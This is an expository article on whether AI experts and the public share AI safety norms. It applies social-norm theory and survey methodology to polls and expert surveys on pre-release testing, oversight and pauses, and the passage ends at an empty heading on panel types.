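# Measuring whether experts and the public share AI safety norms

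## What it means for a norm to be shared

A norm is a rule about what a given kind of actor ought or ought not to do in a given situation. One rule often discussed in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, is that companies should test their AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. These capabilities include helping a user carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Advocates of such rules often cite polls, open letters and published principles as proof that researchers and the public already agree on them. Whether this evidence shows agreement depends on what "agree" means. Most members of a group may each think the rule is right, or the group may hold the rule in common, meaning that its members expect one another to follow it and act partly on that expectation. The usual evidence bears only on whether people privately approve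 of the rule, and it is often weak evidence even of that.

### Norms, forecasts, worries and policy preferences

Survey reports often present forecasts and worries as if they were norms. A forecast is a belief about what will happen. For example, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans said they think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. A person's forecast doesn't determine whether they think developers should have to test their models, since even someone who expects great benefits might want every model tested. A worry is even less like a norm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but this measures how respondents feel about their own prospects, not what they think anyone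 should do.

Policy preferences are much closer to the norm, so they are easier to mistake for it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) asked about government experts testing the most advanced models before release. Both questions concern what the state should do. A respondent may think developers ought to test their systems but not trust a federal agency to supervise them. Another may want compulsory review as a check on large companies, yet see nothing wrong with skipping a test that no law requires. Most people who back the law probably also back the norm, but that is an inference, which a poll on the norm itself could check cheaply.

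*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) comes closest to a direct measurement. It surveyed experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) should do, and nearly all its statements took the form "AGI labs should do X". Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities was among the highest rated, with a mean score of 1.9. Screening the identity of customers, which the paper describes as moderately supported, scored 1.4. These answers record personal normative beliefs, meaning what each person thinks ought to be done, regardless of what others think. The most developed account of social norms does not require such beliefs for a norm to exist.

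### Bicchieri's account of social norms

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, set out this account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2016). It starts from the observation that people often act because of what they believe about others. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) separates two such beliefs from the personal normative belief, which is a person's own view of what ought to be done. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in one's group do, such as "the other companies test before they release". A normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think ought to be done, such as "people at the other companies think we should test". Because a normative expectation is a second-order belief, or a belief about what other people believe,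 a person can hold one without sharing the opinion it describes.

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) restates the 2006 definition. A person must know that she is in a situation to which the rule applies (the contingency clause). She must also prefer to conform provided she believes that sufficiently many others will conform and that sufficiently many others think she ought to (the conditional preference clause). The contingency clause matters for testing because an engineer who regards an upgrade to an existing model as maintenance will not think that a rule about releases applies to it. The definition does not specify how many are "sufficiently many", which Bicchieri and colleagues treat as an empirical matter, though they suggest thinking of at least a majority.

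A norm in this sense can exist without anyone following it. If every developer would test provided that the others did, but each believes that the others don't, they all have the conditional preference and none of them tests. In the lecture slides *Measuring Social Norms*, Bicchieri therefore requires all three parts for a norm that people follow: empirical expectations, normative expectations and the conditional preference.

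The formal version, slightly simplified, makes player i's utility

Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢ × L

where πᵢ is the material payoff, kᵢ (zero or more) is the player's sensitivity to the norm, and L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm inflicts on another player. L counts only where the norm prescribes something, given what the others do. Take two rival developers, with invented payoffs, and the norm "test if the other tests". If both test, each earns 10. If one skips the test and reaches the market first, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both skip, each earns 7. A developer that expects its rival to test compares 10 from testing with 13 − 4k from skipping, because its breach costs the rival 4, and it tests whenever k is greater than 0.75. The same developer, if it expects its rival to skip, has no norm to obey. It compares 7 from skipping with at most 6 from testing, and skips however large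 k is. Private approval of testing enters the calculation only so far as it raises k.

Suppose a survey finds that 90% of the people who decide on releases think developers should test first. This would not establish a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because those people might test regardless of what anyone else did. They might also approve of testing but skip it because they expect their rivals to skip it, or test for a reason unrelated to their approval, such as fear of a lawsuit. Bicchieri and colleagues distinguish several practices that look alike from outside, and the examples below apply their classification to testing.

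| Practice | What sustains it | Why a developer would test |
|---|---|---|
| Rational response | The actor's own interests or concern for others, whatever others do | An untested model could bring lawsuits |
| Custom | Tradition, whose original reason people may have forgotten | The release checklist has always included it |
| Moral rule | Personal normative beliefs | Staff think it wrong to release an untested model |
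| Descriptive norm | Empirical expectations alone | Other developers test |
| Social norm | Empirical and normative expectations, with a preference conditional on both | Other developers test, and think that this one should |

If a competitor stops testing, a moral rule gives people no reason to do the same, whereas a social norm may well collapse. Bicchieri reports, from a 2009 study with Erte Xiao, that when the two kinds of expectation conflict, people go by what they expect others to do rather than by what they think others approve of. So people could stop testing after a few conspicuous untested releases, even if everyone knows that others approve of testing. Even if 90% also believed that their peers approve, the group might share only a moral or prudential rule. One would still have to find out whether anyone's behaviour depends on the expectations.

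Only expectations about a person's reference network count, meaning the people whose conduct and opinions matter to her choice. For someone at an AI company, this network presumably includes rival companies and her own colleagues, and perhaps regulators and large customers, but it need not include the public. The public also has no models to release and so cannot comply with the testing norm, which means the idea of a conditional preference to comply doesn't apply to them. A public poll can show that people approve of the norm and might punish a company that broke it, but not whether developers know or care about that.

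Many writers use "norm" more loosely. Social psychologists who follow Cialdini, Kallgren and Reno (1990) call typical behaviour a descriptive norm and whatever a group deems appropriate an injunctive norm. Using umbrellas in the rain counts as a descriptive norm, and 90% approval of a practice is strong evidence of an injunctive one. Bicchieri objects that these categories are too broad because they do not separate what people would do anyway from what they do because of others. The looser sense is enough for a legislator who wants to know whether voters would think a testing law right, since that depends only on their personal normative beliefs. It is not enough to predict whether developers would keep testing without the law.

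### Rules that organisations adopt as ceremony

Bicchieri's theory is about individuals, but most AI developers are companies, which can adopt a rule on paper with little effect on what they do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that much of an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments, programmes and policies, serves to secure legitimacy. The prevailing view was that this structure coordinates the work. Laws, professions and public opinion shape what an organisation is expected to have, and meeting those expectations helps it avoid looking negligent and attract money and trust. Safety rules are one example, since an organisation needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, an econometric analysis can help justify a plan to investors even if nobody reads or believes it.

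Structures that an organisation adopts for legitimacy often get in the way of its work. The organisation copes by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between its formal policy and its daily practice. Managers keep goals vague and rely on informal arrangements for the real coordination. Inspections become ceremonial too, because a serious one would put the gap on record. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) applies this idea to AI ethics teams. If testing were fully decoupled, a developer would have a published policy, a team that runs the tests and a report on every model, but would release each model on the same day regardless of the findings.

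Decoupling does not require anyone to lie, and the staff of the testing team may believe in their work completely. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence and good faith that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether decoupled structures do harm overall.

Ceremonial endorsement is support for a norm that keeps up appearances but does not guide choices. For organisations, the concept follows fairly directly from Meyer and Rowan. Applying it to one person's survey answer extends their theory beyond what they wrote. The nearest they come is a remark that an organisation's official vocabulary is analogous to the motives that individuals cite to account for their actions. Part of the mechanism does not carry over to individuals, because a company's funding may depend on displaying the right policy, whereas an anonymous respondent gains hardly anything by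 ticking "strongly agree". Someone who signs an open letter is somewhere in between, since their name and reputation are attached to it. But people's statements of support may still not match the choices those statements appear to govern, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### The convergence of AI ethics guidelines

The best-known evidence of consensus on AI comes from documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected and coded 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016, and found eleven principles across them. Five appear in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appears in all 84. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, found a similar pattern in 21 major guidelines, where accountability,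 privacy and fairness each appear in 17 and safety in 15.

These counts are weak evidence that anybody shares the testing norm. Jobin and colleagues coded safety under non-maleficence, along with security, precaution, prevention and bodily integrity, rather than as its own principle. They found that the guidelines mostly interpret harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. A guideline could therefore be counted among the 60 without mentioning dangerous capabilities. Some of the documents recommend tests as one item in a long list of measures, and the auditors and assessors they propose include internal units, customers, users, independent third parties and governments. Jobin and colleagues also reported that, despite their shared terms, the guidelines differed on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern, and how to implement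 them.

The number of principles also depends a good deal on how broadly the coders define their categories. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists one later review that reported a global convergence around 22 principles, rather than five, and another that found 17 in a set of 200 guidelines. None of these counts can be used to estimate what share of researchers or the public holds a principle, because they count documents rather than people. Private companies and government agencies issued 44% of the 84 documents, the United States and the United Kingdom account for more than a third, and no African or South American country is represented independently.

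Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes fairness and dignity as what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely and rationally understand them in conflicting ways, and the conflict appears only when somebody has to put the concept into practice. Medicine copes with similar vagueness because it has a common aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can hold practitioners to account. He argued that AI development lacks all of these. He also argued that consensus on a principle does not justify the specific rules people derive from it, so each further step needs its own defence. Someone might accept that "AI should do no harm" but not that "developers should test a model before release", or accept both but not that "developers should withhold a model that fails". *Towards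 best practices in AGI safety and governance* illustrates this. The experts gave evaluations for dangerous capabilities close to their strongest support, but the paper still lists as an open question what labs should do when they detect such a capability.

Hagendorff made the harsher charge that guidelines mostly have no effect on decisions, and that companies use them to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. He argued this from what he called a theoretical perspective. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that the guidelines have changed the design of AI systems, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) repeats the complaint that guidelines are "toothless", citing critics from 2020 and 2023. The charge may well be right, but neither paper supports it with new measurements.

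People can still share a norm when they hold it for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious or philosophical views endorse the same principle for different reasons. If one expert wants tests because of bioweapons and another because buyers deserve a safe product, and both would hold back the same models, then they share the norm. Of the divergences that Jobin and colleagues found, disagreement about reasons therefore matters least to whether a norm is shared. When people disagree about what a principle means, whom it binds or how to carry it out, they have in effect agreed to different rules.

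### Five ways agreement can fail

Endorsement of the testing norm can be hollow in four ways, and a fifth failure can affect endorsement that is perfectly solid.

Survey respondents may insincerely give the answer that makes them look good, which produces an error called social desirability bias. Bicchieri and colleagues discuss this bias in surveys on child marriage, where respondents may tell a campaigning organisation what it wants to hear or repeat what their own community approves of. Similarly, an employee of an AI company may overstate her support for testing when a safety organisation surveys her, or understate it if her colleagues regard testing as red tape.

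People may also mean different things by the same words. One respondent might take "test" to mean an afternoon of trial questions by the company's own staff, while another takes it to mean a month's work by outsiders. One might count only a public launch as a "release", while another includes use inside the company. The pollster adds their sincere answers together despite these differences. Mittelstadt's complaint about principles therefore applies even to a single sentence.

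People who support a norm when it requires no sacrifice may stop supporting it when they have to give something up. Gallup included a tradeoff in its question, and 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules and 11% were unsure. This is better evidence than answers to a question without a tradeoff. But the respondents did not have to give anything up, and many of them may not consider slower AI development a loss. A manager who stands to lose three months' lead over a rival faces a different tradeoff, and she may have answered honestly before she thought about that loss.

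People and organisations sometimes say they support a norm but don't act on it, which in an organisation is called decoupling. Before concluding that the support was insincere, one has to rule out that they didn't expect others to comply or lacked the authority to act. The developer in the payoff example may have fully approved of testing but skipped the test because it expected its rival to skip it too. An engineer may want more tests but have no say over the release date.

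In the fifth failure, people privately endorse the norm but may not know that others do. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an extreme case, a practice that everybody believes the others endorse when only a minority does. With testing, the mistake might be the reverse. Most of the staff at every company might want tests but assume that the others would rather ship, so nobody proposes a delay. People misjudge each other's opinions even in simple settings. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, one player proposed a division of $10 and a second could reject it. Among the second players, 52% considered it fair to let a coin decide between an even split and an $8–$2 split. The proposers guessed 79% on average, although a correct guess earned them a dollar. If developers' staff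 misjudged one another about testing, the 90% approval found in a survey would be accurate, yet the group would still not be following a social norm. Publishing the result might supply the missing normative expectation, but it would not show anyone that the other companies actually test.

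## Writing a question precise enough to test agreement

Two people who endorse "AI should be safe" may disagree about every release decision a developer makes. A survey question tests whether people share a norm only if those who hold different rules have to answer it differently. Such a question has to specify who must act, what they must do, when the duty arises, what result counts as a failure, which cases are exempt and what should follow if someone breaks the rule.

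### Turning "AI should be safe" into a rule

"AI should be safe" describes a desirable product without specifying what anyone should do. The rewrite below is only an example, and other choices would work just as well at most of its steps.

Respondents need to know who the rule applies to. "Companies should make their AI models safe" would cover a start-up with a homework app as well as the developers of the most capable models. "A company that has spent more than $100 million training an AI model" excludes the start-up, and respondents don't have to guess what a word like "advanced" means.

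The question also needs an action that an outsider could check, such as a company having external specialists test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can observe whether a company has "made a model safe". Specifying external specialists also separates respondents who would trust the company's own staff to run the test from those who wouldn't.

A company could still comply by testing a year after launch, so the rule needs a deadline, such as "before customers can use it". This wording doesn't cover use by the company's own employees. Some respondents will want the rule to cover that too, and the survey writer can ask about it separately.

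So far, the company has to test the model but may release it whatever the result. We can fix this by adding a threshold, so that the company ought not to release the model if the specialists conclude that it would enable a person with no scientific training to make such a weapon. Varying the threshold then lets us distinguish respondents who would stop a release over much weaker results from those who would stop it only over stronger ones.

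Exceptions matter because real cases often fall under them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defensive partners (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Some people who support a rule against releasing dangerous models would say this broke it, and others would call it a sensible way to comply. Adding "except to vetted researchers working on defences" to the question makes clear which rule a respondent is accepting.

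The last part of the question is the consequence of a breach. A respondent may accept the rule but think that embarrassment is enough of a penalty. "The company ought to withdraw the model" is a stronger demand that still concerns what companies should do. Answers to a question about fines would also depend on the respondent's view of the state.

The complete rule now contains three claims, and someone who rejects only one of them has no honest way to answer a single question about all three. Survey writers call such a question double-barrelled. It is better to ask three:

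1. A company that has spent more than $100 million training an AI model ought to have outside specialists test, before customers can use it, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. If the specialists conclude that the model would enable a person with no scientific training to make such a weapon, the company ought not to release it, except to vetted researchers working on defences.
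3. A company that breaks either of these rules ought to withdraw the model.

The number of people who accept all three has to be calculated separately from the number who accept each one. Adding detail also makes questions longer and harder to follow, and a "no" to the first might only mean that $100 million seems too high. The survey writer can check this by splitting the sample randomly in half and changing one detail of the question for one half. More elaborate experiments vary several details at once.

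### An early survey of specific practices

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* was an early survey of experts about specific practices rather than principles. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran it between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

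The 51 respondents were close to unanimous on many of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement, and only one statement lacked majority agreement. For seven statements, agreement reached 98%, or all but one respondent. These included statements on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses).

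Of the six parts of a rule, the statement on dangerous capabilities specifies little beyond the actor. The survey gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of AGI labs and extended the term to companies doing similar research. The statement that these labs should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities" leaves open who runs the evaluations, how thorough they must be, and whether they must happen before release. Another statement required labs to pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It averaged 1.6, and each expert had to decide what "sufficiently" meant.

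Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement. They call the result "a feature, not a bug", because broad support gives later, more detailed work something to build on. They also didn't specify timing, so some respondents may have read a statement as applying now and others as applying only when AGI is close. This is a reasonable way to find candidate norms, but it doesn't show that 98% of respondents would agree with any particular version of the rule.

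Other scores in the same survey suggest how much support for a risk assessment depends on what triggers it. Assessing the risks of a powerful model before deployment averaged 1.9. Treating significant updates like new models, which includes repeating the assessment, averaged 1.1, and treating a lab's internal use of its models like an external deployment averaged 1.0. The last two statements involve somewhat more than an assessment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an expert who strongly favours assessments before a public launch may not favour them in other situations.

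Vague wording can also lower agreement. Putting "appropriate safety restrictions" on deployed models averaged 1.8, but two other practices averaged only 1.3. These were releasing models in stages and keeping powerful models closed-source unless the lab can show that open-sourcing them is safe. Schuett and colleagues suspect that these deployment statements scored lower because they were too general, since the right strategy depends on circumstances. An expert who can think of a good exception to a rule may rate the rule lower, but accept it once it includes the exception.

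### The pull towards agreement

In the expert survey, agreeing with a statement always meant supporting the practice. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they see, perhaps because agreeing takes less effort or because disagreeing feels impolite. This agreement bias, or acquiescence, inflates measured support for any norm stated positively. The experts did not agree with every statement equally, since their average scores ranged from 0.4, for notifying other labs before a deployment, to 1.9. Members of the public, who have usually thought less about these practices, may be more prone to agreement bias.

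A survey writer can estimate the bias by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample. Half see "companies ought to test a model before release", and the others see "companies ought to be free to release a model without testing it". Suppose each person either supports the norm, opposes it or agrees with anything, and nobody is unsure. The people who agree with anything are then counted in both halves, so

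a = A + R − 1

where A is the share who agree with the original, R is the share who agree with the reversed version and a is the share who agree with anything. With invented figures, if 86% agree with the original and 44% with the reverse, a is 30%. Only 56% then support the norm because of its content, and 14% oppose it. The survey reveals nothing about the views of the remaining 30%.

Another remedy for agreement bias is to have people choose between two opposed statements. *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of 1,004 likely voters from February, used both this format and agree/disagree questions. When given a choice, 77% preferred to keep AI under human control, with a dependable off-switch, and 11% preferred to let it run more independently for speed and scale. Later in the poll, 83% agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators promptly shut them down.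 If agreement bias were driving the support, the gap would probably be larger than six points. But the comparison is weak, because the questions differ in content and respondents may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answer.

### What respondents can choose instead

Asking people to choose between options, instead of whether they agree with a statement, creates a new problem because their answers depend on which options are offered. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) mostly used forced choices in its poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them through opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys online, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI published the poll's full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

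| What respondents judged | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
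| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

A clear majority favoured oversight on all eight questions, so that result among these respondents doesn't depend on one choice of wording. The size of the majority is much less certain. It ranged from 59% to 78%, but the questions differ in policy as well as wording. In one, companies build safeguards into their models, while in another, government experts do the testing. The range therefore reflects both the effect of wording and real differences of opinion about the policies.

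For the question that produced 78%, respondents read that mandatory standards would help prevent bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. They read no objection to such standards, although the AI Policy Institute writes that it paired each option with its strongest objection. For the question that produced 59%, respondents first read critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower AI development. The alternatives also differed in appeal. Only 8% chose no regulation over standards, but 22% chose voluntary review over required review, probably because voluntary review still involves some testing.

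The effect is far larger for a ban. AIPI described a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to an almost identical ban by 66% to 21%.

These results are consistent if most voters rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Anyone who ranks the ban first must prefer it to standards, so at most 21% rank it first, apart from sampling error and the 13% who were unsure. At least 42% (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. AIPI interprets the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition. AIPI also found a similar shift in support for a local ban on data centres, which was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the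 alternative included safeguards.

AIPI's highest figure came from an agree-or-disagree question, in which 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems and 6% disagreed. The institute acknowledges that the question named no mechanism, and explains that an off switch might mean control over the specialised hardware that AI systems run on, a developer cutting off customers' access to a model, or someone cutting the power to a data centre. The question also did not specify who may use the switch, or when. A respondent who wants the government to be able to shut down any model would agree, and so would one who wants only the developer to have that power.

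Another question in the poll, with which 84% agreed, was double-barrelled. It combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the demand that Congress ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who accepts the risk but distrusts Congress would have had to misreport one of these opinions.

AIPI has an interest in how these results look. In *New Polling*, about polls it ran in January 2026, it publicised the message that voters "want lawmakers to act". It wrote and reviewed the June questions internally. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat a set of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close, but this checks the panel rather than the questions. The heading of one chart in the report says that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The chart omits three measures that the toplines show below that level, with 62% of Republicans supporting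 required review, 61% government-led standards and 49% shared international standards. Outsiders can find such problems because AIPI published the wording and full results.

### Letting people say they don't know

Many people have never considered whether a company should test a model for dangerous capabilities, and some will make up an answer if they have to pick a side. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about AI in April 2023, called such answers "pseudo-opinions". A "not sure" option means these people don't have to make up an answer, but it also lets others skip a question they could have answered with a little thought.

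A "don't know" option works best when it is distinct from a neutral answer. Schuett and colleagues offered their experts both "neither agree nor disagree" and "I don't know". When asked whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole organisation), 25.5% chose "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents didn't know what the term meant. In *AI Principles*, "not sure" was in the middle of the scale, between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". On a proposal to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), 24% chose "not sure", and they may have been uninformed, undecided or indifferent.

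The order of the answers can also matter. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States. It rotated those two answers so that neither always came first, and kept "not sure", which 14% chose, near the end of the list.

Leaving out a middle answer can make opinion look more one-sided. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. It cites an AIPI poll in which 72% preferred slowing development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The questions differ, but some people who thought the pace was fine would probably choose "slow down" if they had to choose a direction.

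Finally, the survey writer has to decide whether to count unsure respondents in the total. In *AI Principles*, 69% supported the prohibition on superintelligence and 9% opposed it. Excluding unsure respondents raises support to 88%, but that figure describes only those who took a side. A claim that most people share a norm should be based on the 69% figure.

### Why polls disagree about a pause or a ban

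In a survey released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, nearly two-thirds of US adults backed a pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The firm that ran the survey interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI that mentioned both the promised benefits and critics' warnings.

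The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports 64% for two different results. One is support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The other combines the 30% of respondents who think superhuman AI should never be developed with those who would allow it once it is proven safe and controllable. Evidence of safety could satisfy only the latter group, so combining the two hides a large disagreement.

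Respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. An immediate pause won 64% support and "slow, heavily regulated" development won 73%, so at least 37% must have supported both, although a developer can't do both at once. These people may have considered either one better than the present course. Some may also have been agreeing with whatever was on the list. Among the 15% of respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI capabilities, heavy regulation had the most support and a pause came second, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Different people in this group may have given these answers, so the pattern only hints at agreement bias.

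The sponsor also has a stake in the issue, since the institute is campaigning to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Polls with other sponsors and wordings produced quite different figures.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Format | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
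| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Five-point agreement scale | 69% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Rated separately from other approaches | 64% |
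| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful systems | Choice against no regulation | 63% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on certain kinds of AI research | Support or oppose, after views from both sides | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful systems | Choice against mandatory standards | 21% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the rules respondents were asked about. AI "smarter than humans" may seem remote, whereas a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would bind companies immediately. The polls also differ in date and sample. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Rethink Priorities suggested that its 51% was lower than the 58–61% in YouGov's polls because its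 wording was more neutral. But one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60%.

Even with identical samples and dates, polls would not find a single true level of support for a ban, because support depends partly on the alternative. A voter can sincerely prefer a ban to no regulation and also prefer standards to a ban. The 63% is relevant to a legislature that would otherwise do nothing, and the 21% to one that could pass standards instead. The 82% comes closest to measuring a norm, because it concerns what companies should do rather than what the law should be, but respondents did not compare the rule with anything else. A pollster who wanted to know how many people regard a ban as the right rule could ask respondents to rank a ban, standards, voluntary review and no regulation in one question, and report the whole ranking.

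## Surveying experts and the public on the same questions

Pollsters can sample the public from a list of nearly every home address in the country, but there is no equivalent list of AI experts. A survey of doctors can use the medical register, since doctors must be on it to practise, whereas people can build and study AI without registering anywhere. Researchers surveying AI experts therefore have to find a substitute list, and their results depend partly on which one they choose.

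### Lists that stand in for AI experts

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws the people it invites. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so researchers who publish there are an obvious choice. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers two of these surveys. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had 738 respondents from two venues, and the second ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and had 2,778 from six. AI Impacts published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

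Outsiders can check who belongs to a sampling frame of conference authors, but the frame leaves out experts who don't publish, and that gap may be growing. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest edition of the AI Impacts survey, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

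O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a broader sampling frame. They identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, and invited 99,516 of them at random. This frame reaches more people in companies and in other sciences, including some whom few would call AI experts. About 5% of respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all. Even so, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, used Web of Science, an index of journal articles, and wrote only to each paper's corresponding author.

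To find experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center listed people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, then kept those who lived in the United States. Including speakers brings in people from business and policy who may never write a paper. Researchers can also survey the members of a professional association. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI).

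Researchers can also pick specialists by hand, as Schuett and colleagues did for their survey of 51 experts on what AGI labs should do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. These experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This judgment about responsibility is close to a norm, but the Delphi method encourages experts to converge, so they may agree more in the last round than in the first.

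Some surveys recruit experts from several sources. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and the safety researchers from a fellowship programme. The paper does not give the survey's dates, but some participants read an extract from an essay published in June 2024.

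| Survey | People invited | Fieldwork | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at two conferences | 12 June–3 August 2022 | 738 |
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 hand-picked specialists | 26 April–8 May 2023 | 51 |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six venues | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors on arXiv | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 |
| Pew Research Center | Conference authors and speakers in the US | 14 August–31 October 2024 | 1,013 |
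| AI Impacts | Authors at six venues | December 2024 | 1,580 |
| Field | Mostly conference authors, plus contacts | After June 2024 | 111 |
| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors of journal articles | Before October 2025 | 2,352 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | International experts | Late 2025 | 272 |

For the norm that companies should test a model before release, the views that matter most are those of the people who decide on releases. None of these frames suits them, because they are a small group inside a few companies and outsiders have no list of them. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports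 that Palisade acknowledges finding them through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

### Probability panels and opt-in panels

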